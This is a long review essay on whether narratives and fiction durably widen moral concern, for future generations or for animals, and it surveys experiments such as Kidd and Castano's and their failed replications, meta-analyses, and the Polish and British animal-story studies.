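# Do stories durably change concern for future generations and long-term risks?

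## The claim that stories widen concern, and how it can be tested

Many novelists, campaigners and philosophers believe that stories make people care about others who are distant from them, whether in class, nation, species or time. Psychologists use "narrative" to mean an account of connected events happening to characters, whether invented or true. Fiction is a narrative that its author presents as invented. Intergenerational concern is concern for the welfare of people who will live in the future, including the far future. These people would bear the worst effects of long-term risks such as nuclear war, severe climate change or loss of control over artificial intelligence, but they cannot vote, protest or tell us about their lives. Novelists can invent characters to represent them, which is much of the reason why people who worry about these risks are interested in stories.

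CHERI's *Narrative Empathy and Moral Circle Expansion* (2022), an annotated bibliography from a summer research project, suggests encouraging reading because it might "motivate a longtermist commitment", meaning one to giving the far future great weight in present decisions. The reviews it lists deal mostly with health campaigns.

### The argument from history

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gave the claim its most influential modern form. Her *Poetic Justice* (1995) defends what she calls fancy, the imaginative capacity that novels exercise, with Dickens's *Hard Times* and Richard Wright's *Native Son* among the examples. According to West's *Law and Fancy* (1997), Nussbaum holds that fancy matters to moral decisions in general and to the sense of justice in particular, so judges need it too. Through fancy we learn what another life is like from the inside and come to care how that life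 goes, though West adds that it is only part of our capacity to get beyond egoism. Nussbaum borrows from Adam Smith the figure of the judicious spectator, who feels with the parties to a dispute but has no stake in it. A novel reader is in much the same position, so reading is practice for judging. Because the claim concerns habits that form over years, an experiment in which one short story fails to move a group of undergraduates would not refute it.

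The historian Lynn Hunt turned the idea into a causal claim about the eighteenth century. In *Inventing Human Rights* (2007), she links the rise of rights to novels written as letters, especially Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* and *Clarissa* and Rousseau's *Julie*. "Readers of novels learned to extend their purview of empathy", she writes, as quoted in The American Prospect. Letters show the reader a character's inner life, and Pamela is a servant. The argument is that readers who had shared her fears found it harder to think of ordinary people as bodies that a court might torture for a confession. According to Harvard Gazette's *The literary roots of human rights* (2008), an account of one of her lectures, Hunt allowed that it might be "rather a stretch" to link novels to the abolition of torture, but she thought that neither judges nor Enlightenment writers could have ended it without some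 such change in how people saw one another's pain.

English law listed 222 capital offences in the eighteenth century but only four by 1861. In *A History of Violence*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2011) points out that growing wealth cannot easily explain such reforms, because incomes barely rose before the nineteenth century. Printing advanced early enough to have contributed, since the efficiency of book production had grown 25-fold by 1700 and most Englishmen could read by the eighteenth century. Pinker calls it "plausible" that reading history, journalism and fiction got people used to seeing things from other people's points of view and so made cruelty less appealing.

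This account is plausible but unproven. The presses that printed *Pamela* also printed pamphlets against torture, so the timing cannot separate the effect of novels from the effect of arguments. Pinker himself lists other pacifying forces: strong states, commerce, and the spread of abstract reasoning. Leebaw (2008), in *Book Reviews*, observes that some of the evidence against Hunt's account comes from Hunt's own book. The three novels that Hunt relies on most have heroines, and men wept over them, yet the declarations of rights that followed excluded women, and the French revolutionaries guillotined Olympe de Gouges, who had demanded rights for women. If sympathy for a heroine extended to other women, they should have been among the first to gain rights. Novelists also sensationalised violence against women, and torture has returned in an age of far wider literacy. Hunt answers that rights,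 once declared, have a logic that excluded groups can use to claim them, but that is a different mechanism from empathy.

More cases of this sort would not help much, because nobody assigned eighteenth-century novels at random and there is no second eighteenth century to compare with the first. Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, concede when discussing the British slave trade that historical causes are hard to disentangle even where the record is rich. They judge that a moral movement ended the trade, since it was still highly profitable in the years before Parliament outlawed it in 1807. Even if they are right, we would still not know whether the movement's members were influenced by novels, sermons, Quaker meetings, or the testimony of people who had been slaves.

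Suzanne Keen, a literary scholar, raises a different doubt. She accepts that readers feel with characters, but argues in *Empathy and the Novel* (2007), and again in her handbook entry *Narrative Empathy*, that this feeling seldom results in documented altruistic action. Patrick Colm Hogan, also a literary scholar, objected that Keen was holding fiction to an unreasonable standard of "moral heroism". She replied that the standard came from Nussbaum and others who had praised novels for their moral effects. Her reply seems fair, since anyone who credits novels with helping to end judicial torture is already claiming that readers acted.

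### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing several things that a story might change. One is the ability to work out what others think and feel, which psychologists call theory of mind. They test it by, for instance, asking people to name the emotion in a photographed face. People who do well on such tests are not necessarily kind, since a con artist needs the same skill, and Keen notes that people use empathy itself to manipulate others.

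Empathy means sharing or being moved by another person's feelings, not just identifying them. Keen distinguishes it from sympathy, which is feeling for someone without necessarily feeling the same emotion, and from personal distress, an aversive reaction that turns readers' attention back to themselves and leads them to put the book down. The difference between empathy and distress matters for stories about catastrophe because a harrowing scene may produce either.

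Granting someone moral standing means judging that their interests count, which does not require much feeling. A person may hold on principle that people born in 2300 matter as much as people alive now, yet never be moved by the thought of any of them. A reader may also cry over one fictional girl in 2300 without changing any of their views about the billions of other people alive then.

The last of these is priority, or how important a person thinks an issue is compared with others, together with actions such as voting, giving and changing one's habits. People's stated beliefs can differ widely from their priorities and actions. Anthis and Paez report that about 87% of American adults believe farmed animals can feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do, while the share calling themselves vegetarian has stayed around 5 or 6% since 1999. They distinguish an attitudinal moral circle, which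 people describe when asked, from a behavioural one, which their choices imply.

A change in one of these outcomes may well make the next more likely but does not guarantee it, so measuring the first does not show whether the fourth has changed.

### Transportation

The leading account of how a story could change someone's mind begins with absorption. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, define transportation as a state in which attention, feeling and mental imagery focus on a story's events. In their questionnaire, readers answer fifteen items on a seven-point scale, including whether they could easily picture the events and whether their minds wandered.

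Green and Brock contrast transportation with the careful weighing of arguments. Someone weighing an argument brings in other knowledge and looks for flaws. A transported reader is less able to draw on that knowledge and less inclined to stop and do so, and therefore argues back less. Events in the story may also feel like personal experience, which is a powerful source of attitudes. Readers also grow attached to characters, and what a liked character believes or suffers then influences their attitudes.

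The main test story, "Murder at the Mall", is a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a small girl to death in a shopping centre. Across experiments with between 69 and 274 participants, readers who were more transported, or absorbed in the story, held beliefs closer to those it implied and judged its sympathetic characters more favourably. This pattern alone is weak evidence that transportation changes beliefs, because people who already agree with a story may be more easily transported by it. In the fourth experiment, Green and Brock therefore used reading instructions to manipulate transportation, and where it fell, story-consistent beliefs fell too. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference.

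Absorption in a story can persuade readers of whatever the story implies, generous or not. A reader absorbed in "Murder at the Mall" has no obvious reason to become kinder to psychiatric patients. Green and Brock cite earlier work by Gerrig and Prentice in which readers of fiction accepted plainly false assertions, including that mental illness is contagious.

Later research has modified the theory but not overturned it. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, describe absorption as rising and falling during a story, and cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) in which narratives met less resistance than other messages even when the intent to persuade was obvious. But one pooled analysis found that narratives shifted beliefs and attitudes less than statistics did, though they shifted intentions more. Green and Appel add that most studies in this literature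 measured effects immediately or shortly after the story.

For stories to widen concern for future people, readers' attachment to particular characters must also spread to future people as a class. Pinker points to experiments by Daniel Batson and others in which reading a person's words raised empathy both for that person and for the category the person represented. Future people are an odd category, however, because the only ones a reader can encounter are invented.

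### Measuring the moral circle

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person thinks count morally, together with how much each counts. The historian W. E. H. Lecky used the image of a widening circle in 1869, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it popular in 1981. Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, turned it into a questionnaire, the Moral Expansiveness Scale. Participants place thirty entities in one of four zones:

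| Zone | What placing an entity there means | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Inner circle | Highest concern; a personal responsibility for its treatment | 3 |
| Outer circle | Moderate concern; a much weaker obligation | 2 |
| Fringes | Minimal concern; no obligation | 1 |
| Outside | No concern; feeling any would be extreme or nonsensical | 0 |

Totals run from 0 to 90. In the first study, 117 Americans averaged 44, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) of 12.3. Participants placed family and friends at the centre of their concern and ranked villains last, below plants. Scores correlated with empathy but were distinct from it, which supports treating the two as separate outcomes. They also predicted volunteering and a stated willingness to make sacrifices for others, beyond what older measures predicted.

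The scale's thirty entities fall into ten groups, ranging from family through stigmatised people and animals to the environment, but none of the groups is people not yet born. A person's total may rise because they start to care about something new or because they care more about something they already cared about. A high score among keen readers also does not show that reading produced it. Kirkland et al. (2022) compared 36 countries and linked wider circles of concern to generalised trust, the belief that most people can be relied on, and trusting people may also differ from others in what they read.

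### What a fair test requires

Random assignment deals with that last problem. If a coin toss decides who reads the story, trusting, bookish or kind-hearted people land in both groups in about equal numbers, so a later difference between the groups larger than chance would produce must come from what the experimenter gave them. If the comparison group reads nothing, the story may have an effect merely because it brought up the topic. Giving that group a factual article on the same topic tests whether the story form itself adds anything.

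Two further safeguards are pre-registration and replication. With pre-registration, researchers publish their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the data, so they cannot quietly pick whichever of twenty outcomes came out well. Replication means repeating the study with new participants, preferably more of them, and it proved important for the much-publicised reading experiments of 2013.

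Researchers usually report the size of a change as a standardised effect, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation:

d = (average of readers − average of non-readers) / standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. g is d corrected for small samples. A standardised beta comes from a regression and is also in standard deviations of the outcome. Suppose that a story widens moral circles by d = 0.2. On the Moral Expansiveness Scale, with a standard deviation of 12.3, this is about 2.5 points, equivalent to the average reader moving two or three of the thirty entities one zone inwards. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader has about a 56% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen non-reader, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. The 56% is the normal cumulative probability of d/√2, here 0.14.

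Researchers can easily miss effects of this size or see them where none exist. To have an 80% chance of detecting d = 0.2, an experiment needs nearly 400 people in each group. Green and Brock's first experiment had 97 people in total. A sample of that size, split into two equal groups, would have the same chance only if the true difference were nearly d = 0.6. But a small shift still matters if it lasts and the film that causes it reaches tens of millions of viewers.

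Testing whether a change in concern lasts means asking the same questions again after an interval. A practical schedule is to ask immediately, after some days, after a month and after a year. An immediate answer may reflect a passing mood, or a participant's guess at what the researcher hopes to hear. After some days the mood has gone. After a month, people have seen a good deal of other news and entertainment, so a change that remains starts to look like an attitude. A year is the minimum reasonable follow-up when the concern is for people who will not be born for decades. Any change is likely to fade, though psychologists have also reported a sleeper effect, in which persuasion grows after exposure. Long follow-ups are harder to interpret because participants drop out, and those whom the story moved may be the most likely to answer again.

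## Literary fiction and empathy: the 2013 experiments and their replications

The best-known experiments on whether fiction helps people understand one another appeared in the journal *Science* in 2013, in "Reading literary fiction improves theory of mind" by the psychologists David Kidd and Emanuele Castano. Science in the Classroom's *A point to reading* reprints the paper with explanatory notes. Their claim was narrower than Nussbaum's. They asked only whether readers get better at working out what other people think and feel, not whether they become fairer or kinder. They credited the improvement to literary fiction, not to stories in general. They reasoned that the inner lives of literary characters are hard to make out, so readers have to infer what nobody states. Popular fiction tends to have consistent, predictable characters, so readers can follow the plot with less guesswork about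 minds.

### The five experiments

Since nobody has a good measure of literariness, Kidd and Castano relied on reputations and prize juries to choose literary texts. These included pieces by Chekhov, Don DeLillo and Lydia Davis, excerpts from finalists for the National Book Award, and prize-winning short stories. The popular texts were excerpts from Amazon bestsellers, such as Gillian Flynn's *Gone Girl*, and stories from an anthology of popular fiction. The non-fiction texts were magazine articles on subjects like potatoes and bamboo. Each participant read one short text, or nothing, and then took the tests.

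The main measure was the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which has 36 photographs showing only the area around an actor's eyes. For each photograph, the participant picks which of four words, such as "joking" or "insisting", best describes the person's state of mind. One experiment used photographs of whole faces instead.

| People | Comparison with literary fiction | Test | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
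| 86 | Non-fiction | Eyes | 0.05 |
| 114 | Popular fiction, or no reading | Whole faces | 0.08 |
| 69 | Popular fiction | Eyes | 0.04 |
| 72 | Popular fiction | Eyes | 0.05 |
| 356 | Popular fiction, or no reading | Eyes | 0.06 |

A P value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the type of text had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when P is below 0.05. Kidd and Castano obtained the values in the table after adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender and education.

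In all five experiments, readers of literary fiction did better on average. Readers of popular fiction did no better than people who had read nothing. Kidd and Castano combined the reading groups from all the experiments and found a statistically clear advantage for literary fiction (P < 0.001). It accounted for about 2% of the variation in scores, or roughly d = 0.3.

The results were less consistent on tests of understanding thoughts rather than emotions. In two of the experiments, participants predicted what someone with a mistaken belief would do, and reading made no difference to their performance. In two others, participants used minimal cues to infer what a cartoon face was thinking or feeling. In the experiment with 72 people, literary readers got 89% of these items right and popular readers 85%. In the experiment with 356 people, the two groups differed only on the easier items,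 where literary readers got 98% right and popular readers 96%.

These figures give reasons for doubt even without a replication. If the true effect was d = 0.3, an experiment with 70 people split into two groups had about a one in four chance of detecting it, so five favourable results in a row would have been unlikely. A real effect tested on adequate samples also tends to produce some P values far below 0.05, but the adjusted values here all lie between 0.04 and 0.08. Van Kuijk, Verkoeijen and colleagues, in *The Effect of Reading a Short Passage of Literary Fiction on Theory of Mind* (2018), ran a formal check of this kind on the 2013 paper's results and judged them to be weak evidence.

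The choice of texts was also a problem. *"Literary" vs. "popular" fiction again* (2016), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, objects that Kidd and Castano drew conclusions about whole categories of writing from a few examples they had picked themselves. An article about potatoes also differs from a Chekhov story in more than being true. It is not mainly about people, so a memoir would have been a fairer comparison.

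### The attempts to repeat them

Three research groups working in parallel with the same texts carried out one large replication. In *Does reading a single passage of literary fiction really improve theory of mind?*, Panero and colleagues (2016) report randomly assigning 792 participants to literary fiction, popular fiction, non-fiction or no reading. The readers of literary fiction did not score significantly higher on the eyes test than any of the other groups.

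The failed replication is strong evidence against an effect as large as the original one, but much weaker evidence against an effect half that size. If the four groups were about equal, each had nearly 200 people. A comparison between two such groups has about an 85% chance of detecting d = 0.3, but only about a one in three chance of detecting d = 0.15.

Kidd and Castano objected that random assignment had failed, and that the replicators should have excluded people who did not read the texts or did not take a test of familiarity with authors. The replicators answered each point in *No support for the claim that literary fiction uniquely and immediately improves…* (2017). Their most telling reply was that Kidd and Castano did not get their original pattern of results even when they reanalysed the data in the way they considered most appropriate. The replicators added that they wanted better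 measurement and more modest claims, and were not trying to prove that literary fiction has no benefit.

In 2018 the Social Sciences Replication Project published its attempts to repeat 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. The reading study was among those that did not replicate. FORRT's *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that the project collected more data after an unsuccessful first stage and still did not reproduce the result. It also lists four experiments by Samur and colleagues, none of which found any effect.

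Kidd and Castano, who ran the original experiments, report three pre-registered attempts to replicate their results in *Reading literary fiction and theory of mind* (2018). They assessed these with the "small telescopes" method, which tests whether a replication can rule out effects large enough that the original study had a reasonable chance of detecting them. By this standard, one replication succeeded and the other two were uninformative failures. They also measured how much weight participants gave to a person's intentions when judging an action. Literary fiction had the expected effect in one experiment, no significant effect in another, and the opposite effect in the third. Their account of popular fiction was better supported, since participants in two experiments found its characters more predictable and stereotyped.

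FORRT's atlas records six replications: four failures, one mixed result and one success. The success is a paper by van Kuijk and colleagues that repeated the largest of the 2013 experiments. Zwaan (2018), a coauthor, explains in *a replication with wrinkle* that the paper began as an English version of a replication the team had already published in a Dutch journal, where they reported no significant effect. The atlas lists the Dutch article as a failure, so it appears to count the same replication twice, once as a failure and once as a success. The result must be close to the threshold for significance, since the two reports reached different conclusions about it. When the team pooled the direct replications, the average effect was not significant.

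### Absorbed readers, one week later

Most of these experimenters tested people right after they had read a single short text. Dodell-Feder and Tamir (2017), in *Fiction reading has a small positive impact on social cognition*, note that few researchers have checked whether gains last, and name a pair of Dutch experiments by Bal and Veltkamp as an exception. Bal and Veltkamp also measured concern for others, which is closer to what campaigners hope for than skill at reading faces. Participants rated themselves on seven statements, such as whether they are often touched by things they see happen. They did this before reading, right afterwards, and exactly a week later.

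In one experiment, 66 students read either the first part of a Sherlock Holmes story or newspaper reports about riots in Libya and the nuclear disaster in Japan. In the other, 97 students read either newspaper reports or the first chapter of José Saramago's novel *Blindness*, in which a man suddenly goes blind while waiting at a traffic light. The researchers chose news reports that described individual people's experiences, which makes them a much better comparison for fiction than articles on topics such as bamboo.

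After a week, empathy had changed no more among the fiction readers as a whole than among the newspaper readers. A difference appeared only when the researchers accounted for how emotionally absorbed each reader had been. Students who became absorbed in the Holmes story were slightly more empathic a week later, and those who did not were less empathic. In the *Blindness* experiment, only the decline among unabsorbed readers differed clearly from the change in the newspaper group. These differences by absorption explained about 1% of the variation in later empathy in each experiment. None of them appeared immediately after reading, which the researchers took as evidence of a sleeper effect.

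The group averages are less encouraging. These experiments produced the result most unfavourable to fiction, −0.55, among the 53 that Dodell-Feder and Tamir pooled. Chance differences between the groups probably explain part of the gap, because the students who read the Holmes story started with somewhat lower scores.

Splitting readers by absorption also weakens the causal claim, because readers were randomly assigned a text but not a level of absorption. Absorbed readers may have been more imaginative, in a better mood, or more willing to take the exercise seriously, and any of these could affect how they described themselves a week later. The researchers adjusted for empathy before reading, but that does not account for differences in how readers' empathy would have changed anyway. Comparing absorbed fiction readers with absorbed newspaper readers does not solve the problem either, because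 the text influences who gets absorbed. The *Blindness* chapter absorbed its readers more than the news did, so the absorbed readers in the two groups probably differed somewhat.

The two scales also had overlapping questions. Readers reported whether they felt sorry for the characters on the absorption scale, and whether they feel sorry for people with problems on the empathy scale. The scales were only weakly correlated, so this overlap cannot fully explain the finding. But the finding is still a correlation, even though it comes from an experiment, because readers were not randomly assigned to be more or less absorbed. A better test would randomly assign them to conditions that make absorption more or less likely, as Green and Brock did with their reading instructions, and then follow them for a week.

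### What the pooled results show

Individual experiments have given conflicting results, so it makes sense to average them. Dodell-Feder and Tamir combined 14 studies, with about 3,500 participants, in which researchers randomly assigned people to read fiction, non-fiction or nothing. Fiction readers did better on measures of social understanding, empathy and helping. The average effect was g = 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true values compatible with the data) of 0.02 to 0.29.

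Leaving out any one of four studies pushed this average's P value above 0.05. For the eyes test alone, the estimate was 0.13, and its interval included zero. Dodell-Feder and Tamir calculated that a new experiment would need 1,102 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect the size of the overall average, even with a one-sided test. That is more than three times as many people as any of the 2013 experiments had.

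Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction*, repeated the analysis on 70 experiments with more than 11,000 participants, pre-registering it and including a wider set of outcomes. Their overall estimate was almost the same, and the larger pool allowed them to break it down.

| Experiments pooled by Wimmer and colleagues | g | 95% confidence interval |
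|---|---|---|
| All | 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.21 |
| Compared with reading non-fiction | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| Compared with reading nothing | 0.23 | 0.14 to 0.32 |
| Published | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Unpublished | 0.04 | −0.11 to 0.18 |
| Outcome: empathy | 0.16 | 0.07 to 0.24 |
| Outcome: understanding mental states | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| Outcome: judgments of outgroups | 0.14 | −0.07 to 0.35 |
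| Outcome: moral thinking | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.18 |

The estimated effect of reading fiction depends on the comparison group. It is 0.23 when fiction readers are compared with people who read nothing, but some of that may come from a spell of quiet concentration before the test rather than from the story. Comparing them with non-fiction readers separates the two and lowers the estimate to 0.10. Even that may overstate fiction's effect when the non-fiction is about plants or planets rather than people.

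The gap between published and unpublished work is also worrying, though it fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.051) and two other checks found no sign of publication bias. Wimmer and colleagues note that their checks do not rule out that researchers left disappointing studies unpublished. If they did, the true average is lower than 0.14. A single sitting with a story probably has little or no effect.

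Studies of lifetime reading find stronger associations than the experiments do. Researchers commonly measure lifetime reading by asking people to pick out real authors from a list that also contains invented ones. Across 114 such studies with some 30,000 participants, Wimmer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between reading fiction and a range of mental abilities. This is equivalent to about d = 0.32, more than twice the experimental effect.

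Much of the excess comes from abilities that have little to do with empathy. Reading had a correlation of 0.43 with verbal ability and 0.26 with general cognitive ability, but only 0.11 with empathy and 0.09 with understanding mental states. The last two are equivalent to about d = 0.2, a little above what the experiments show. Verbal ability may inflate even these two figures, because people with large vocabularies read more novels and may also find it easier to choose between the words on the eyes test. Understanding others well may also lead people to enjoy novels, rather than the reverse. Or a lifetime of reading may improve empathy in a way that one short story cannot. Only this last explanation would support Nussbaum's view, and researchers can test a modest version of it by assigning people more to read.

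### Longer reading

In *The Impact of Fiction Reading on Social Outcomes*, Dodell-Feder, Liu and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned adults aged 18 to 25 to spend four weeks reading literary fiction, reading non-fiction, or not reading for pleasure. The reading groups were to read for 45 minutes a day, five days a week, for a total of 15 hours. Participants mostly kept to the schedule and answered about 88% of the questions on the texts correctly. Of the 287 people who enrolled, 210 provided complete data.

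The researchers combined several measures into three scores, for theory of mind, empathy and social functioning. Social functioning included loneliness and the number of people someone sees regularly. The fiction readers did not outscore either of the other groups on any of the three. The non-fiction readers scored higher on empathy than the people who had given up reading, and higher than the fiction readers on two individual measures. It is hard to see why, since their texts were mostly about natural science, and chance is a plausible explanation. Readers who were more absorbed in the fiction did not benefit more, which is a further reason for caution about the Dutch experiments.

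The trial was too small to settle the matter. With about 70 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true effect was about d = 0.46 or larger, so it cannot rule out an effect of 0.15. It does make it unlikely that 15 hours of reading turns a small gain into a large one. Dodell-Feder and colleagues also tested people some days after they had finished reading, so they would have missed a brief boost. Some psychologists think the positive results reflect such a boost, in which a story about people temporarily puts readers in the frame of mind for thinking about people. Wimmer and colleagues found that longer reading assignments did not produce larger effects, which fits this view better than the idea that reading is practice. However, most of the texts in their pool were between 1,500 and 6,000 words long, so we can't infer much from this finding about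 whole novels.

Evidence on whole books is scarce and conflicting. Of the studies Dodell-Feder and Tamir pooled, only Pino and Mazza's required participants to read an entire book, and they note that it yielded some of the largest effects. Wimmer, Currie, Friend and Ferguson later ran two experiments on social and moral cognition, and in one of them participants read a whole book over seven days. Some of their measures were harder to fake than a questionnaire, such as tracking participants' pupils and gaze during sad videos and asking what animated triangles were thinking. Wimmer and colleagues cite this work among the field's null results.

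### From reading faces to caring about distant people

If the pooled estimate of 0.14 is right, fiction readers would score on average about half a point higher than the comparison group on the 36-photograph eyes test. A randomly chosen fiction reader would have about a 54% chance of outscoring someone in the comparison group.

The "empathy" category in the table also includes the eyes test, which Wimmer and colleagues class as a measure of empathy because it requires people to recognise emotions. Most other researchers class it as a measure of theory of mind. Part of the pooled gain in empathy is therefore a gain in reading faces, a skill we can't use on people who haven't been born yet. Being better at noticing that a colleague is upset might even direct a person's sympathy towards those who are already close.

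The outcomes closest to widening the moral circle are moral thinking and judgments of outgroups, and the confidence intervals for both include zero. Fiction may still affect these outcomes, since the estimates did not differ significantly from those for empathy, and the interval for outgroups is wide enough to include a useful effect. But the results offer little support for the claim that novels broaden moral concern. The correlation between lifelong reading and moral thinking was 0.08, also not distinguishable from zero, although Nussbaum's claim about habits formed over many years would lead us to expect the clearest difference among lifelong readers.

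We also know little about whether fiction does harm. Only about a fifth of the pooled experimental results concerned undesirable outcomes such as prejudice. Wimmer and colleagues left out some experiments on whether readers pick up false beliefs from fiction because they lacked a comparison group that read no fiction.

Wimmer and colleagues pooled no outcomes that measured concern for future generations or the perceived importance of long-term risks. Kidd and Castano chose texts on widely varying subjects because their hypothesis was about a general skill that readers could apply to anyone. Writers who want readers to care about a particular group usually put members of that group in the story, as researchers have done in experiments with stories about animals.

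## Stories about animals and the limits of moral concern

Like future people, animals cannot vote, argue their own case or return a favour. Studies of animal stories also measure moral concern more directly than the eyes test does, because researchers ask readers how much animals' welfare should count.

Anna Sewell's *Black Beauty* (1877), in which a working horse tells the story of its life, is the famous precedent. According to Małecki and Sorokowski's *Human Minds and Animal Stories* (2019), readers of the novel sent angry letters to newspapers, joined humane societies and pressed politicians for laws against cruelty to horses, with some success. The two authors think it is harder to make readers care about animals than about the servants and slaves in other influential novels. A novelist can show privileged readers that a servant's mind is much like their own, but animals cannot put their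 experience into words, and people have long taken this as a reason to doubt that animals suffer.

### A monkey in a crime novel

For their largest experiment, Małecki, Pawłowski and Sorokowski (2016, *Literary Fiction Influences Attitudes Toward Animal Welfare*) persuaded Marek Krajewski, a bestselling Polish crime writer, to include an episode of animal cruelty in his next novel. In it, people take a monkey named Clotho from her mother, burn her with cigarettes and torture her. Before the book came out, 1,833 people recruited through Facebook and a book lovers' website entered a quiz for a chance to win a copy. The researchers randomly assigned 921 of them to read three pages about Clotho, and the rest to read a passage in which a stranger asks the hero to take on a case.

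Everyone then answered 53 questions, supposedly about the personalities and opinions of Krajewski's readers. Seven of these measured attitudes to animal welfare, on a combined scale from 7 to 49 points. For instance, participants said whether human needs should always come before those of animals, and whether whaling should stop even if people lose their jobs. Readers of the monkey episode averaged 33.2 and the others 31.7. The standard deviation was 6.7, so the difference was about d = 0.22, less than half the gap between people with and without pets.

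Few experiments on fiction come this close to ordinary reading, and the sample was large enough to detect a small effect. But the comparison passage had nothing to do with animals, so, as Małecki and colleagues acknowledge, the episode may simply have brought animals to mind just before people answered questions about them.

A later experiment partly addressed this problem by measuring concern a week after the reading. Among 62 high-school students, those who had read about Clotho still showed more concern than those who had read an article about the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle. The difference was about d = 0.55, more than twice the immediate effect among Krajewski's fans. Małecki and Sorokowski considered a sleeper effect, in which a story's influence grows over time, but the two samples were too different to establish one by comparison. With about 31 students in each group, only a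 large difference could have reached significance, so 0.55 is probably an overestimate.

The researchers also surveyed 410 people who had read Krajewski before, once before the new novel was published and again two months after. By then 99 had read it, and their attitudes to animals had not improved relative to those of the other 311. This is limited evidence that the story's effect fades, because people chose whether to read the book and the monkey's story was only one episode in it.

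### Stories that made no difference

The same team tried several other texts, mostly on students, using the Higgs article for comparison.

| Text | What happens | Concern for animals in general |
|---|---|---|
| Gail Eisnitz, *Slaughterhouse* | A worker describes how horses die in an abattoir | Rose |
| Oriana Fallaci, magazine report | A surgeon keeps an animal's severed brain alive | Rose slightly |
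| Dostoyevsky, *Crime and Punishment* | Drunken peasants beat a mare to death while a child protests | No change, but rose when the researchers cut the child |
| Alice Walker, "Am I Blue?" | A horse loses his companion | No change |
| Marshall Saunders, *Beautiful Joe* | A milkman cuts off a dog's ears and tail | No change |
| Mark Rashid, *Considering the Horse* | A teenager and a horse learn to trust each other | No change |

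Małecki and Sorokowski suggest that Walker's essay failed because its African-American narrator seemed remote to Polish students, and that Dostoyevsky's sobbing child made readers feel manipulated. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers thought of them after seeing the results and did not test them. They had no explanation for *Beautiful Joe*.

Three experiments tested the role of cruelty. In two of them, a toned-down version of Eisnitz's account had no detectable effect. In the third, 89 students read the original, the toned-down version or an even milder one, and the original produced the most concern. If this is right, writers face a trade-off, because the scenes most likely to change readers' minds are also the most likely to make them stop reading.

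The book's experiments do not support its closing assurance to campaigners that they may use such stories: "We guarantee positive results." Four of the six texts in the table left general concern unchanged, and a campaigner would have had trouble predicting which ones.

### Three pre-registered experiments

Petterson, Currie and colleagues (2022) tried to repeat the Polish result with stricter comparisons in *The effect of narratives on attitudes toward animal welfare and pro-social behaviour*. They recruited native English speakers in Britain through a website that pays research participants, and excluded those who failed checks on attention, comprehension or reading time. Participants answered the same seven questions about animals and said whether they would give £1 of their payment to an animal charity. In the first experiment, £1 was about two-thirds of their payment.

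In Experiment 1a, 363 participants each read roughly 1,000 words about a capuchin monkey called Clotho. One group read a translation of Krajewski's episode, in which the researchers had replaced the burning and electric shocks with shouting and loud noises. Another read a true story, adapted from a biography of a monkey that belonged to the Canadian painter Emily Carr. The third read a factual description of the species, covering its diet, size and habitat. On a scale from 1 to 7, average concern for animals was 5.52 after the fiction, 5.42 after the true story and 5.34 after the description. Neither these differences nor those in willingness to donate were statistically significant.

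For Experiment 1b, the researchers recruited another 121 people to read an article about dark matter and compared them with the three earlier groups. Fiction readers showed more concern than this new group, but the comparison was not randomized because the new group joined later. A test across all four groups, adjusted for pets, diet and interest in the text, found no significant difference.

Experiment 2 used the original, violent episode again. Its 184 participants read either the episode or an unrelated piece of non-fiction, and average concern was almost identical in the two groups, at 5.46 and 5.45.

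In Experiment 3, the 290 participants read fiction or narrative non-fiction in which the victim was either a monkey or a lizard. This time the fiction readers showed more concern than the non-fiction readers, whichever animal they had read about.

| Experiment | Fiction readers compared with readers of | Difference in concern (d) | Willingness to donate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | A true story about a monkey | 0.11 | No clear difference |
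| 1a | A factual description of a monkey | 0.20 | No clear difference |
| 1b | An article about dark matter | 0.35 | Higher |
| 2 | Unrelated non-fiction | 0.01 | Lower |
| 3 | Non-fiction about the same kind of animal | 0.37 | No clear difference |

The donation results are especially inconsistent. Judging by the published rankings, fiction readers were about 14 percentage points more willing to give than the comparison group in Experiment 1b, but about 15 points less willing in Experiment 2. Petterson and colleagues add that a 2018 paper by Małecki's team also found no effect on willingness to donate. A short story may well make people express more concern for animals, but nobody in either programme has shown that it reliably makes them donate money.

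### Why the two programmes disagree

Petterson and colleagues suspected that the Polish effect came from comparing an animal story with a text about another subject. The difference in subject may explain part of the effect. Readers of a factual description of a monkey scored slightly higher than the dark-matter group (d = 0.15), although chance could easily explain a gap that small. But in Experiment 3 everyone read about an animal and the fiction readers still scored higher, so the subject cannot be the whole explanation.

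The softened violence doesn't explain the difference either. The original episode had no effect in Experiment 2, while the milder one did better in Experiment 1b, the opposite of what the Polish tests of cruelty would predict.

British readers may have had less room to become more concerned, since they already averaged over 5 out of 7. Petterson and colleagues put the Polish average below 4.11, which would be much lower, but the total that Małecki and colleagues published for their 1,833 readers works out at about 4.8 per question. The British readers in Experiment 3 also started from a high level, and fiction still made a difference.

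Another difference between the samples is that Krajewski's fans were reading a favourite author's unpublished novel in their own language, while the British participants were paid to read a translation. Małecki and Sorokowski found that the monkey episode worked largely by absorbing readers, so those who were keener to begin with may have responded more, though nobody has tested this.

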